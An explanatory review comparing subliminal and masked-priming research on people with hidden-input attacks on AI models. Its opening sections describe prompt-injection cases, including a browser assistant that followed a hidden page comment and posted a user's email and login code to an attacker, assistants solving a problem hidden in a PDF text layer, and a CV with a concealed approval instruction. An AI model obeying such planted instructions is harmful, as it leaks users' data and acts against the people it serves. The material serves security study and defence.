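# Imperceptible Inputs: What They Do to People and to AI Models

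## What an imperceptible input is and how its influence is measured

When a word flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and a pattern then covers it, most people cannot say what the word was, and any effect on their behaviour is small and brief. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described a much larger effect on the AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The user asked the assistant only to summarise a page, but it followed instructions hidden in a comment on that page, collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both where an attacker could read them.

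Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's. They demonstrated the attack themselves and reported the flaw to Perplexity before publishing.

An imperceptible input is one whose effective part a person does not perceive, such as the flashed word or the hidden comment. Psychologists have studied how such inputs affect people since the 1880s. Research on how they affect AI models is newer and belongs mostly to computer security. The two fields use the same terms with slightly different meanings, and they measure influence in different units. They also differ in who is influenced. Psychologists study whether a stimulus changes the behaviour of the person who missed it, whereas in the browser example a person missed the text and an AI model acted on it.

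### Three senses of the word

An input can be imperceptible because it lies below the sensory threshold, meaning that it reaches the eye or ear too briefly or too faintly for the person to notice. Examples include subliminal stimuli, such as a flashed word, and perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker adds to an image or sound to alter a model's output.

An input can also be imperceptible because no screen displays it. The file behind a web page contains comments and labels that the browser does not show, but software that reads the file still receives them.

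An input can also be fully visible but mean nothing to the reader. For example, a string of characters may look like noise, or a choice between two ordinary wordings may seem irrelevant to the question that follows.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Devil is in the Context*, which classifies attacks on AI systems. They ask separately whether a person can see a planted instruction and whether the person could understand it once it was exposed. For example, a plain English sentence in a page's source code is hidden but readable, while an encoded sentence printed on the page is visible but unreadable. Whether an instruction is visible depends on how the material is viewed, and whether it is understandable depends on the reader's languages and training. The classification covers only instructions, so it leaves out wording that changes an answer without giving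 an instruction.

Only the below-threshold sense of "imperceptible" has an exact human counterpart. An experimenter can show a person a faint stimulus, confirm that the person missed it, and measure its effect. This is impossible with undisplayed text, because it never reaches the person's senses. For input that is visible but meaningless, the nearest human case is when something people plainly see, such as the order of options on a form, influences them without their noticing the influence. Psychologists usually treat such cases separately. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) defines unconscious processing to exclude cases where people consciously perceive the stimulus and miss only its effect on them.

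### Two thresholds for people

There are two ways to establish that someone did not perceive a stimulus, and *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews the long debate over them. The first is to ask the person. A stimulus is below the *subjective threshold* when the person reports seeing nothing. The second is to make the person guess, for instance whether a hidden digit was larger or smaller than five. A stimulus is below the *objective threshold* when the person does no better than chance on such an awareness test.

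Subjective and objective measures can disagree. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had participants compare slightly different pressures on a finger. The participants reported no awareness of a difference but still picked the right answer more often than chance. Psychologists long inferred that the objective threshold is lower than the subjective one, but Jimenez and colleagues cite some experiments in which the two coincide and others in which the subjective threshold is lower.

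Asking people what they saw is subject to what psychologists call the criterion problem. Two people can have the same faint impression, and the bolder one will report seeing something while the more cautious one reports nothing. Having people guess can also mislead, because they may be too bored to try by the end of a long session. The test may also ask about the wrong feature. If the experimenter thinks people are influenced by whether a digit is above or below five, asking them to identify the exact digit is too hard, and they may fail despite having seen enough to be influenced. When people guess above chance but report seeing nothing, some psychologists conclude that they were partly conscious of the stimulus, and others that unconscious processing guided the guess. Stockart and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers with opposed views, found no definitive way to decide between these interpretations.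 They recommend collecting both measures and stating which one a claim relies on.

A finding can depend on which threshold researchers choose. In his 1983 experiments on hidden words, Anthony Marcel counted participants as unaware if they scored under 60% on a test where chance was 50%. Two years later, Cheesman and Merikle used a stricter threshold and could not reproduce his result.

For scoring an awareness test, Stockart and colleagues favour a measure of sensitivity written d′ ("d-prime"). It compares how often a person says "yes" when the stimulus is there (the hit rate, H) with how often the person says "yes" when it is not (the false-alarm rate, F):

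d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The value d′ measures how well someone detects a stimulus, and a d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two cases apart. Unlike d′, the effect size d discussed below measures how much a stimulus changes what people do.

### What ε limits

Researchers who attack image models seldom begin with an awareness test. They limit the size of the change instead. A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. If x is the original list of values and δ the perturbation, the usual rule is

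|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

With ε = 8 (written as 8/255 in some papers), each colour value may rise or fall by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Within that limit, the attacker computes the pattern of changes that moves the model's output furthest.

A small ε generally makes a change hard to see, but ε does not measure visibility. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a photograph very slightly changes many pixel values by a lot, yet hardly anyone will notice. Conversely, a change that is small by this kind of numerical measure can alter what people see. The measure also treats every pixel alike, although people look harder at edges and at the main object. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared a family of such measures, and several more elaborate ones, with human judgements and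 found that none matched them.

The rate at which people detected altered images at the same ε differed widely between two studies. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers picked out the altered image 35% of the time at ε = 4, which the paper treats as chance level, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, and caught 27.4% of the altered ones at ε = 8 and 42% at ε = 16.

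Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the altered images passed, even with people looking for them. A psychologist would also consider how often participants wrongly flagged clean images, which was only about 7% of the time at ε = 8 and 2% at ε = 16. With those rates, d′ is roughly 0.9 and 1.9, both well above zero. As a group, the participants could tell altered images from clean ones, though any single altered image had a good chance of getting through. "Imperceptible" in this literature often means something closer to "seldom noticed", which may be enough for an attacker but would not meet the objective threshold.

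In a second test, Zhao and colleagues held ε at 16 and varied the attack. Participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four methods, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from another. Because every image was altered and participants had to choose exactly half, these percentages rank the methods but are not detection rates. Still, they show that two perturbations under the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

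Some researchers have therefore grown wary of the word "imperceptible". *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not claim that its perturbations are imperceptible, even at ε = 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some changes within that limit, computed against an unusually robust model, also changed what a human viewer thought the picture showed. This observation was informal, made on small images without a controlled test.

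### What a model receives

Thresholds of this kind describe what people can perceive, whereas a model receives numbers. For an image, these are the pixel values, often after resizing, and the model receives the exact difference when one pixel's blue value changes by three steps. For text, they are tokens, which are words or fragments of words that software has converted into numbers from a fixed list. If the software extracts text from a file, a white sentence on a white page yields the same tokens as a black one.

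Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, demonstrated the gap with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. In the PDF's extractable text layer, Howard added a sixth problem and several odder requests, including one for a cryptographic signature. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, worked from the file. Both solved the sixth problem and noted that it did not appear on the page, but neither carried out the other hidden requests. When given a clean copy of the quiz, neither solved any such problem. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

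A model's mistake can do more harm when the model is part of an *agent* than when it only fills in an answer sheet. An agent is an AI model that reads material such as web pages, files or screenshots and takes actions with tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the usual tools. The agent works in a loop in which the model produces text that requests an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as further input. Whatever the agent opens therefore helps determine its next step.

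*Prompt injection* exploits this loop. It is text or other content, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives an example in which a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application. Older software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model predicts the next token from a single stream containing both, so no built-in boundary marks where the recruiter's request ends and the candidate's text begins. Developers can train a model to respect such a boundary, and Howard's two assistants partly respected it.

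Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has been hijacked if the user asked for a summary, but has done its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. An injection does not have to be hidden, although most of those on the web seem to be. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some further sources, confirmed about 15,300 injections, and found about 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers do not display. An agent that works only from screenshots would never receive those, but it is exposed to text too faint for a person to notice in the image. *Unseeable prompt injections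 in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports this exposure from a follow-up study of AI browsers.

### Measures of influence

Psychologists usually report an effect size, d. It is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within a group:

d = (mean of treated − mean of untreated) / standard deviation

Suppose a hidden word makes people answer 15 milliseconds faster on average, and individuals typically vary by 40 milliseconds. Then d is about 0.38.

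A d becomes easier to grasp as a probability. Pick one treated and one untreated person at random and ask how often the treated one scores higher. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread σ, the difference between two such people also follows a normal curve. Its average is dσ and its spread is √2·σ, since the variation of two people adds up. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

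P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve lying below a given point. For d = 0.38 this gives about 61%, against 50% for no effect at all. For d = 0.002 it gives 50.06%: in 10,000 such pairs, the treated person would come out ahead about 5,006 times and behind 4,994 times.

The formula assumes two separate groups. Many priming experiments instead test each person with and without the hidden word, then divide the average difference by the spread of those individual differences. When d is calculated this way, the formula becomes Φ(d) and gives the share of people who shift in the expected direction. For the same d of 0.38, that share is 65%.

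Security researchers report an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on what counts as success, although it looks simpler than d. Zhao and colleagues altered photographs so that models would describe a different picture, and scored the descriptions by how many keywords of that other picture they contained. On the model GPT-6 Luna, the success rate for one set of images was 78%, 57% or 18%, depending on how strict the keyword test was. The rate also depends on the form of the input. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models and found that compliance with real injections reached 8% when the models received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Chang and colleagues conclude that success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable with each other.

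For subtler influences researchers can look at the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. The log-odds of answer A over answer B is

L = ln(p(A)/p(B))

and the influence of a cue is the change in L when the cue is present. Log-odds register a shift long before the answer flips. They can also mislead about its practical weight. A change of 0.4 moves an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 60%, but moves a 98% preference only to 98.7%. And if a system always outputs the likelier answer, a nudge from 49.9% to 50.1% reverses its behaviour completely, though the change in log-odds is under 0.01.

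Multiplying a difference in log-odds by √3/π, about 0.55, gives an approximate d. A d of 0.38, for example, matches a shift from 50% to about 67% in a yes-or-no choice. But d is hard to compare between people and models because the standard deviation it divides by measures different things. In a human experiment, the standard deviation describes how people differ. A hundred trials on one model are more like a hundred tests of one person, and the spread among them reflects which prompts or images the researcher chose. With a narrower set of prompts, the same influence would yield a larger d.

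The inputs are also prepared differently. A psychologist picks a word in advance and shows it to every participant, while an attacker may run hundreds of rounds of computation on a single image before the trial that counts, so the success rate partly measures the attacker's effort. The outcomes also differ in kind. A hidden word can change the timing of a keypress by a few milliseconds, while an altered image can lead a model to send a login code to a stranger.

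A fairer comparison is to run the same task with and without the imperceptible part and report how often the decision changes. Howard's quiz used this design, with a clean copy as the control. An attack success rate alone can overstate the influence of the imperceptible part, because some models would give the attacker's preferred answer without it.

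## What the mind does with a masked stimulus

Masked priming is a comparison of this kind. The same person does the same simple task hundreds of times, and researchers compare the responses according to which hidden stimulus came just before each one. Psychologists have relied on the method since the early 1980s to find out what a stimulus does to someone who did not see it.

### One trial, in milliseconds

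In a 1998 experiment, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to judge whether a number was smaller or larger than five. The timings below are averages for tasks of this type from *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (2009), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet.

A string of random letters, the first mask, appears briefly in the middle of the screen. A digit such as 1, the prime, then replaces it for 42 milliseconds. A second mask, another string of letters, covers the same spot for about 64 milliseconds. The target, for instance a 3, then appears and is easy to read. The participant presses one key for "smaller" or another for "larger" as fast as possible, usually within a second. The second mask hides the prime more than the first does, because it replaces the prime's image before the participant has had time to take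 it in.

In this trial the prime and the target call for the same key, which makes the trial congruent. If the prime had been an 8, the trial would have been incongruent. The priming effect is a person's average response time on incongruent trials minus their average on congruent ones. Someone who averages 532 milliseconds after incongruent primes and 520 after congruent ones has a priming effect of 12 milliseconds. One person's response times vary by far more than that from trial to trial, so researchers need many trials. The average categorisation experiment had 485.

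According to Tal and Mudrik's *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024), it is widely accepted that unconscious effects last no more than a few hundred milliseconds. How the effect changes within that time depends on the type of priming. When the prime works through its meaning, as when "doctor" speeds up the reading of "nurse", the effect shrinks as the gap between prime and target grows. When the prime directly triggers a key press, the effect can grow with the gap at first. At some intervals it reverses, and people respond more slowly when the prime and target call for the same key press than when they call for different ones. One explanation is that the brain suppresses the response the prime started.

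### Average effects and what changes them

Van den Bussche and colleagues screened 749 studies and kept 54, eight of them unpublished. The 54 studies included 156 experimental conditions. The researchers excluded any condition in which the prime lasted 100 milliseconds or more. In some studies, participants sorted targets into categories, as in the number task. In others, they decided whether a string of letters was a word (lexical decision) or read a word aloud (naming).

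The average effect was d = 0.80 for categorisation (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.00) and d = 0.47 for lexical decision and naming together (0.36 to 0.59). Because each person did both kinds of trial, these figures correspond to about 79% and 68% of people shifting in the expected direction. The size of the shift is hard to infer from d, which also depends on how much the effect varies between people. A 10-millisecond effect gives d = 0.80 if individual effects have a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds, and averaging over hundreds of trials keeps that variation small.

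The categorisation results differed widely with the materials:

| Condition in categorisation tasks | Average d |
|---|---|
| Primes also appear as visible targets | 1.08 |
| Primes never appear as targets | 0.57 |
| Small category, such as digits | 1.09 |
| Large category, such as animals | 0.38 |
| Primes are symbols | 0.91 |
| Primes are words | 0.51 |

The first two rows bear on a dispute about whether people process the meaning of a hidden stimulus. Dehaene's primes had also served as targets, so participants had pressed a key for each one many times. In 2001 Markus Damian suggested that participants had simply learned to connect the shape of a 1 with the "smaller" key. When he used primes that participants never had to respond to, the effect disappeared. In the pooled data, such learned connections seem to account for much of the effect, but some of it remains without them.

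Lexical decision gives a cleaner test. "Doctor" and "butter" are both words and call for the same key, so if people respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor" than after "butter", the key can't explain the difference. Van den Bussche and colleagues conclude that people can process hidden words for meaning, but their evidence is weakest for lexical decision. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a usual sign that researchers have left null results unpublished. The average effect size was 0.50 in published conditions and 0.22 in the few unpublished ones, which was not reliably above zero. Only four of the 68 conditions reported a d′ for how visible the prime was.

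More of the categorisation studies reported d′, and in those studies priming rose with visibility. Van den Bussche and colleagues fitted a line to these results, which predicted an effect of 0.44 at a d′ of zero. They took this as evidence that priming occurs without awareness, but that inference depends on accurate d′ measurements. Random error in d′ flattens the line and raises its value at zero, so unreliable awareness tests could account for part of the 0.44.

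### The dispute over awareness tests

Awareness tests are often short. Stockart and colleagues cite a count from 12 studies in which the priming task averaged 335 trials and the awareness test only 82. With so few trials, it is hard to detect someone who sees a little, such as a person who answers correctly 60% of the time when guessing would give 50%. A researcher would need about 210 trials to detect such a person nine times out of ten, and more than 850 if the person's true rate were 55%.

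The problem gets worse when researchers use the test to remove "aware" participants after the experiment. Suppose 50 participants see nothing and guess, while another 50 see a little and have a true accuracy of 60%. The awareness test has 80 trials, and the researcher removes everyone who scores significantly above chance, meaning 48 or more correct. About two of the guessers reach that score by luck, so about 48 guessers stay. The partly aware participants average 48 correct, but their scores typically vary by about 4.4 in either direction, so about 23 of them score below the cutoff and also stay. Nearly a third of the 71 people left in the supposedly unaware group therefore saw something.

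Suppose the prime produces an effect of 20 milliseconds in the partly aware people and none in the rest. The average effect in the remaining group is then 23 × 20 / 71, or about 6.5 milliseconds. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds among both the partly aware and the unaware people, this average is about two and a half standard errors above zero, enough to pass the usual significance test. The group's average score on the awareness test is about 51%, so a researcher could easily report unconscious priming, although the unaware people showed none.

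This is an instance of regression to the mean. People picked for a low score on a noisy test tend to score closer to their true level next time. The 23 misfiled participants averaged about 55% on the test, and on a second one they would average 60%. In *Regressive research* (2017), the psychologist David Shanks uses a retest to check whether the selected participants really are unaware. Their scores should stay the same if they are, and rise if some of them were misfiled. Shanks also simulated people who had no unconscious effects, and those who reported not seeing the prime still showed substantial priming. This false effect disappeared completely only when the simulated awareness measure had no error.

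Stockart and colleagues list several statistical checks for this problem without endorsing any one of them. One, published in 2023, estimates how large an effect could appear solely because aware participants were misclassified as unaware. The researcher treats the lowest scorers as truly unaware and shuffles the labels on their trials, which removes any real priming they had. Everyone else keeps their priming effect. The researcher then draws new awareness scores for all participants, with as much random error as the real test has, applies the original cut-off and records the average effect among those classified as unaware. The researcher repeats this a thousand times and counts the observed effect only if it exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

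The check's developers accept Shanks's main point that, without some such correction, nobody can convincingly claim an unconscious effect after removing participants. They gathered 35 effects from 12 studies and could run the check on 19 of them. The original studies had reported five of those 19 as significant, and two of the five remained significant after the check.

They also argue that low reliability does not necessarily mean awareness tests are bad. Reliability means how well a person's score on one half of the test predicts their score on the other half. Only four of the 18 experiments they examined reached the usual standard of 0.7. But if nobody can see the prime, all differences between people's scores are due to chance, and even a perfect test would have a reliability near zero.

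They also reject some earlier corrections. Several of these assume that priming rises in a straight line with awareness, which nobody has convincingly shown. In simulations without any unconscious effect, two of the corrections gave false alarms far too often, in one case more than 75% of the time. The new check kept false alarms to about 5% but reduced power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With 165 simulated participants, all unaware, and 200 awareness trials, it detected a true effect of d = 0.2 about 70% of the time. It did worse with shorter tests or more aware participants. So the three effects that failed the check may still be real.

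In the priming task, low statistical power hides real effects and, if journals prefer positive results, exaggerates the published ones. In the awareness test, it makes unconscious priming easier to claim, because a short test seldom detects above-chance performance, and researchers may then treat "not significantly above chance" as "at chance". In *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024), Stein and colleagues collected new data on priming by meaning, varied how long the prime stayed on screen, and analysed the results in different ways. They found that removing participants afterwards, using small samples and relying on ordinary significance tests could all lead to a false claim of unconscious priming. They recommend larger samples and Bayesian tests, which can measure support for the absence of an effect. They say that many past experiments, including some of their own, fall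 short of this standard.

Another common argument for unconscious priming relies on a missing correlation. If priming depended on seeing the prime, people who see it better should show more priming, and often they do not. Berkovitch and Dehaene made this argument in 2019 for grammar, after finding that a hidden noun or verb sped up responses to a visible word of the same class. But noise in both measures hides correlations:

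observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of priming × reliability of awareness)

If each measure has a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.3, which a study of 40 people would fail to detect about half the time. In *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2019 data and found low reliability in both tasks, which they consider a better explanation for the missing correlation. They also pooled studies of grammatical priming and found that the awareness tests had low power and that participants could identify the "subliminal" words better than chance. This is stronger evidence against the original claim than low reliability, which would also be consistent with nobody having seen the words.

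### Unseen instructions and sums

Around 2012 several groups reported that hidden stimuli could do far more than speed up a key press. Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people read whole phrases and solved sums without being aware of seeing them. Liad Mudrik and colleagues reported that people combined an unseen object with its background and registered whether they belonged together. Other researchers have since challenged Sklar's findings on several grounds, and Mudrik and others later failed to replicate the result on objects and backgrounds.

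François Ric and Dominique Muller made the most striking claim in 2012, that people can follow an unseen instruction to add unseen digits. In their experiments, a hidden word instructed participants either to add two hidden digits or merely to represent them. An unseen 2 and 3 sped up the response to a visible 5 only after the instruction to add. To produce this result, people would have to read the instruction without seeing it, keep it in mind, apply it to the digits, do the sum, and switch tasks from trial to trial.

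Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment under a plan that reviewers approved before data collection. The word "add" or "feel" appeared for 30 milliseconds between two masks of 80 milliseconds each. Next came another mask for 100 milliseconds, two digits for 20 milliseconds, and a mask for 1,200 milliseconds to leave time for the addition. Finally, a visible character appeared, and participants indicated whether it was a digit or a letter. The long delay made the original claim even more surprising, since unconscious effects usually fade much sooner.

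Tal and Mudrik also tested awareness more carefully than Ric and Muller, who had asked participants to name the hidden pair out of all possible pairs. That task is so hard that someone who had seen one digit could still fail. Ric and Muller also had not tested whether anyone saw the instruction. Tal and Mudrik asked participants to choose between the correct pair and a wrong one, and they tested the instruction the same way. They also adjusted the contrast for each person so that the stimuli were as strong as possible while remaining hidden.

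The 126 participants in the final sample scored 50.3% on the instruction and 50.0% on the digits, almost exactly chance. The instruction did not change the effect of the digits. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no such change than if there was one. Asking people after every trial what they had seen might have distracted them and weakened the priming, so Tal and Mudrik ran a second experiment of the same size without that question and closer to the original. It did not reproduce the effect either.

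The main weakness of the first experiment is that Tal and Mudrik excluded all but 126 of the 269 people they tested. They also added some of the exclusion criteria during data collection. The result was the same when they applied only the criterion set in advance, which left 195 people. Aware participants wrongly classified as unaware are also less of a concern here, because they would tend to create a false effect, and the experiment found no effect. Tal and Mudrik limit their conclusion to arithmetic that a person starts flexibly in response to an unseen instruction. Retrieving a familiar sum from memory may still be possible without awareness.

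A null result like this one could hide real effects. If a hidden prime speeds up half the participants by 10 milliseconds and slows the other half by 10, the average effect is zero even though the prime affected everyone. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 26 null effects from eight studies with 470 participants. One of its five tests repeatedly split each person's trials at random into two halves and checked how often both halves showed an effect in the same direction. If the prime really affects a person, in either direction, the halves should agree more often than chance. Three existing tests detected nothing in the effects they could be applied to. The split-half test and another new test each flagged two of the 26, when about one would be expected by chance.

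For comparison, Yaron and colleagues ran the two new tests on 136 null effects from other areas of psychology and found hidden individual effects in 62% and 69% of them. Most of these concerned how confident people felt when giving one answer rather than another, where stable personal habits are to be expected, so the contrast with unconscious processing is less sharp than it looks. Among 15 more ordinary effects in perception and attention, one test flagged five and the other six. Yaron and colleagues also found that typical studies of unconscious processing have too few participants and trials to detect small effects of this kind reliably. But they calculated that if even one in eight of the unconscious-processing data sets contained a real effect, their more sensitive test should have flagged more than it did.

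### What defenders and critics now agree on

Shanks and Mudrik both belong to the group around Stockart and colleagues, which voted on its recommendations and kept the ten that at least two thirds supported. Nine other questions stayed open, including one that is central to the dispute. Some members think a hidden prime should affect response times more than it affects people's guesses about the prime. To compare the two, a researcher uses each response time to infer which kind of prime came before it, and checks whether these inferences are right more often than the participant's own guesses. Several studies have made this comparison and found no difference. Either the priming came from what little people could see, or converting response times into yes-or-no inferences discards too much information to show a difference.

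One argument for unconscious priming does not require participants to be completely unaware of the prime. With some masks, lengthening the gap between prime and mask makes priming stronger while the prime becomes harder to see. If priming came only from conscious perception, it should weaken as visibility falls. So far researchers have shown this pattern mainly with simple stimuli, and some critics think a single process could still produce it.

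Researchers agree more about method. The group recommends testing awareness of the same feature that supposedly causes the priming, with enough trials to detect weak awareness. Where possible, researchers should run the test within the main task, because visibility changes from moment to moment. The group thinks some misclassification is unavoidable with current tests and says researchers must explain why it does not account for their result.

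Its members also accept that unconscious effects are sometimes small and do not always replicate, and that selective publication has made the evidence for them look stronger than it is. They still disagree about how far unconscious processing extends. Some think it reaches working memory and the control of one's own actions, while others limit it to overlearned, automatic responses much like reflexes.

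## Whether unseen stimuli change what people choose and do

The popular idea of subliminal influence concerns purchases and votes, and it owes much to James Vicary, a market researcher from New Jersey. In 1957 Vicary claimed that he had raised popcorn sales by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1% by flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca Cola" on a cinema screen during a film. Other researchers failed to reproduce the result. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that Vicary admitted in 1962 that the experiment was "a gimmick".

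By then the story had spread. The psychologist Lynn Huestegge notes in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* that Vicary's invented figures influenced legislation in several states. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites surveys showing that about 75% of Americans have heard of subliminal messages and 62% of US adults believe they are constantly exposed to them. It also cites a pooled estimate from earlier experiments on subliminal persuasion, in which the correlation between exposure and choice was about 0.06 (a d of about 0.12).

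### Flashed brands and thirsty people

In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) reported that flashing a brand name could make people favour that drink, but only if they were thirsty. During a visual detection task, participants were shown the name of an iced tea, "Lipton Ice", 25 times for 23 milliseconds each. A control group was shown "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string made from nearly the same letters. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a common mineral water, said how much they intended to drink each, and rated their own thirst. The brand name made Lipton Ice more popular among thirsty participants and had no such effect on the others. In a second experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty, and found the same pattern.

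On this account, the flashed name steers someone who already wants a drink towards a particular one, rather than creating the desire. Other studies from the same period are consistent with this. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, found that when people were already thirsty, unseen words about thirst affected their behaviour and made an advertisement aimed at thirst more persuasive. In *Unconscious affective reactions to masked happy versus angry faces influence consumption behavior* (2005), unseen smiling faces led thirsty participants to pour and drink more. Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* describes a 2002 experiment in which researchers inserted a dozen frames of a Coca-Cola can and a dozen of the word "thirsty" into an episode of *The Simpsons*. Viewers rated themselves 27% thirstier afterwards, while a control group became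 slightly less thirsty.

Karremans and colleagues tested awareness by asking a separate group to report the flashed word, but someone who had seen a few letters could still fail this test. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, point out that some people in other experiments could detect words shown for only 17 milliseconds. They designed their own study to deal with this problem and to measure what people consumed, whereas Karremans and colleagues had measured only what people said they would choose.

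Participants played a computer game in which a logo flashed for 10 milliseconds, 24 times in each two-minute block. The logo belonged to one of two invented brands of dextrose pills, which the experimenters presented as an aid to concentration. Between blocks, participants could take pills from two bowls, one for each brand. Tired participants ate more pills of the flashed brand than of the other, but rested participants did not. Afterwards, each person had to pick which of the two logos had been flashed. The study's main weakness is that its analysis included only 61 people.

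Showing that a flash affects thirsty people and not others takes an especially large sample, because a researcher has to compare the flash's effects in the two groups, and each estimate has its own random error. For a given effect in thirsty people, this takes about four times as many participants as testing only thirsty people to show that the flash affects them. Researchers can also test many needs and moods, and each one they try is another opportunity for a chance result that looks like an effect.

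Huestegge tried to replicate the brand effect with larger samples. The first experiment compared a well-known drink brand with a similar non-word in 230 participants, some of whom were made thirsty. Some results suggested that the brand name might have worked. The second experiment tested 146 people, all made as thirsty as possible, and the flashed brand had no effect on which product they chose.

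This conference report has less detail than a journal article. If the 146 people were split evenly into two groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.46, but could easily have missed one of d = 0.2. So the result is evidence against the larger effects that the early studies suggested, but a small effect on thirsty people remains possible.

Two further studies suggest that any such effect would be of little use to an advertiser. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that a flashed brand influenced thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop, but the effect was gone when they put 15 minutes between the flash and the choice. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of a drink to students for 17 milliseconds, after warning half of them that the flash was coming and could affect their behaviour. The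 British Psychological Society reports that the warning protected those students from the flash's influence.

### Unseen numbers and estimates

People who have just considered a number, even an arbitrary one, tend to give estimates close to it. This effect, called anchoring, is large and replicates well when the number is visible. In 2005 and 2006, two teams reported that unseen numbers could also anchor estimates. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, repeated both teams' experiments with larger samples and preregistered plans.

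In a study published in 2005, Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich asked participants to think about a question, such as the price of an average mid-range car, while watching flickering letters for a minute. A high or low number appeared ten times among the letters, for 33 milliseconds each time, hidden by symbols. Across two experiments with a total of 76 participants, people shown the high number gave higher estimates, with a pooled effect size of d = 0.69.

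Röseler and colleagues repeated the car question with 165 participants and anchors of €10,000 and €40,000. If the anchors had worked, the high-anchor group would have given higher estimates. Instead, it averaged about €19,400, while the low-anchor group averaged about €24,400. The difference (d = −0.15) was in the wrong direction and well within what chance would produce. Without a few extreme answers, d was −0.03.

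The anchors were not fully hidden. When participants had to say which of two numbers had appeared, they got 5.7 out of 10 right on average, where guessing would give 5. Partial visibility should normally strengthen an anchor's effect, so in one respect the lack of an effect is more telling. But Röseler and colleagues raise the possibility that people who glimpsed the number felt manipulated and overcorrected. The experiment had other flaws, including that some participants took part at home and that the researchers changed an exclusion rule during data collection because it would have removed about a third of the sample. The rule change did not affect the result.

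The 2006 experiment, by Marieke Reitsma-van Rooijen and Dancker Daamen, used much shorter flashes. A 10 or a 90 appeared for 17 milliseconds before each of 15 simple letter tasks, and participants then estimated the probability that a lung plague would return to India within a year. Estimates moved toward the flashed number (d = 0.87) only when the experimenters asked for a quick answer. This was hard to reconcile with the car experiment, in which participants had taken their time.

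With 170 participants, Röseler and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.10 under time pressure and d = 0.23 without it, neither reliably different from zero. Because of the pandemic, they tested 59 of the participants online, where they could not check the timing of the flashes. This time they also did not test whether people could see the numbers.

The two replications combined put the effect of an unseen anchor between −0.21 and 0.22, with 95% confidence. That excludes an effect near 0.69, though Röseler and colleagues accept that a very small effect could exist. They also note that the original findings had p-values of 0.025, 0.041 and 0.050, all close to the usual limit of 0.05. If an effect is real and a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, only about one significant result in nine should fall between 0.025 and 0.05, so three out of three suggests luck or selective reporting.

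### Likes and dislikes with an unnoticed source

People can also fail to notice a pattern in things they see clearly. In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported that people came to prefer a cartoon character that had repeatedly appeared next to pleasant words and pictures, even if they had not noticed the pairing. Their method, the surveillance task, keeps participants busy looking for a different character. Each pair stays on the screen for a second and a half, so the stimuli are not subliminal, though participants can miss the connection between them.

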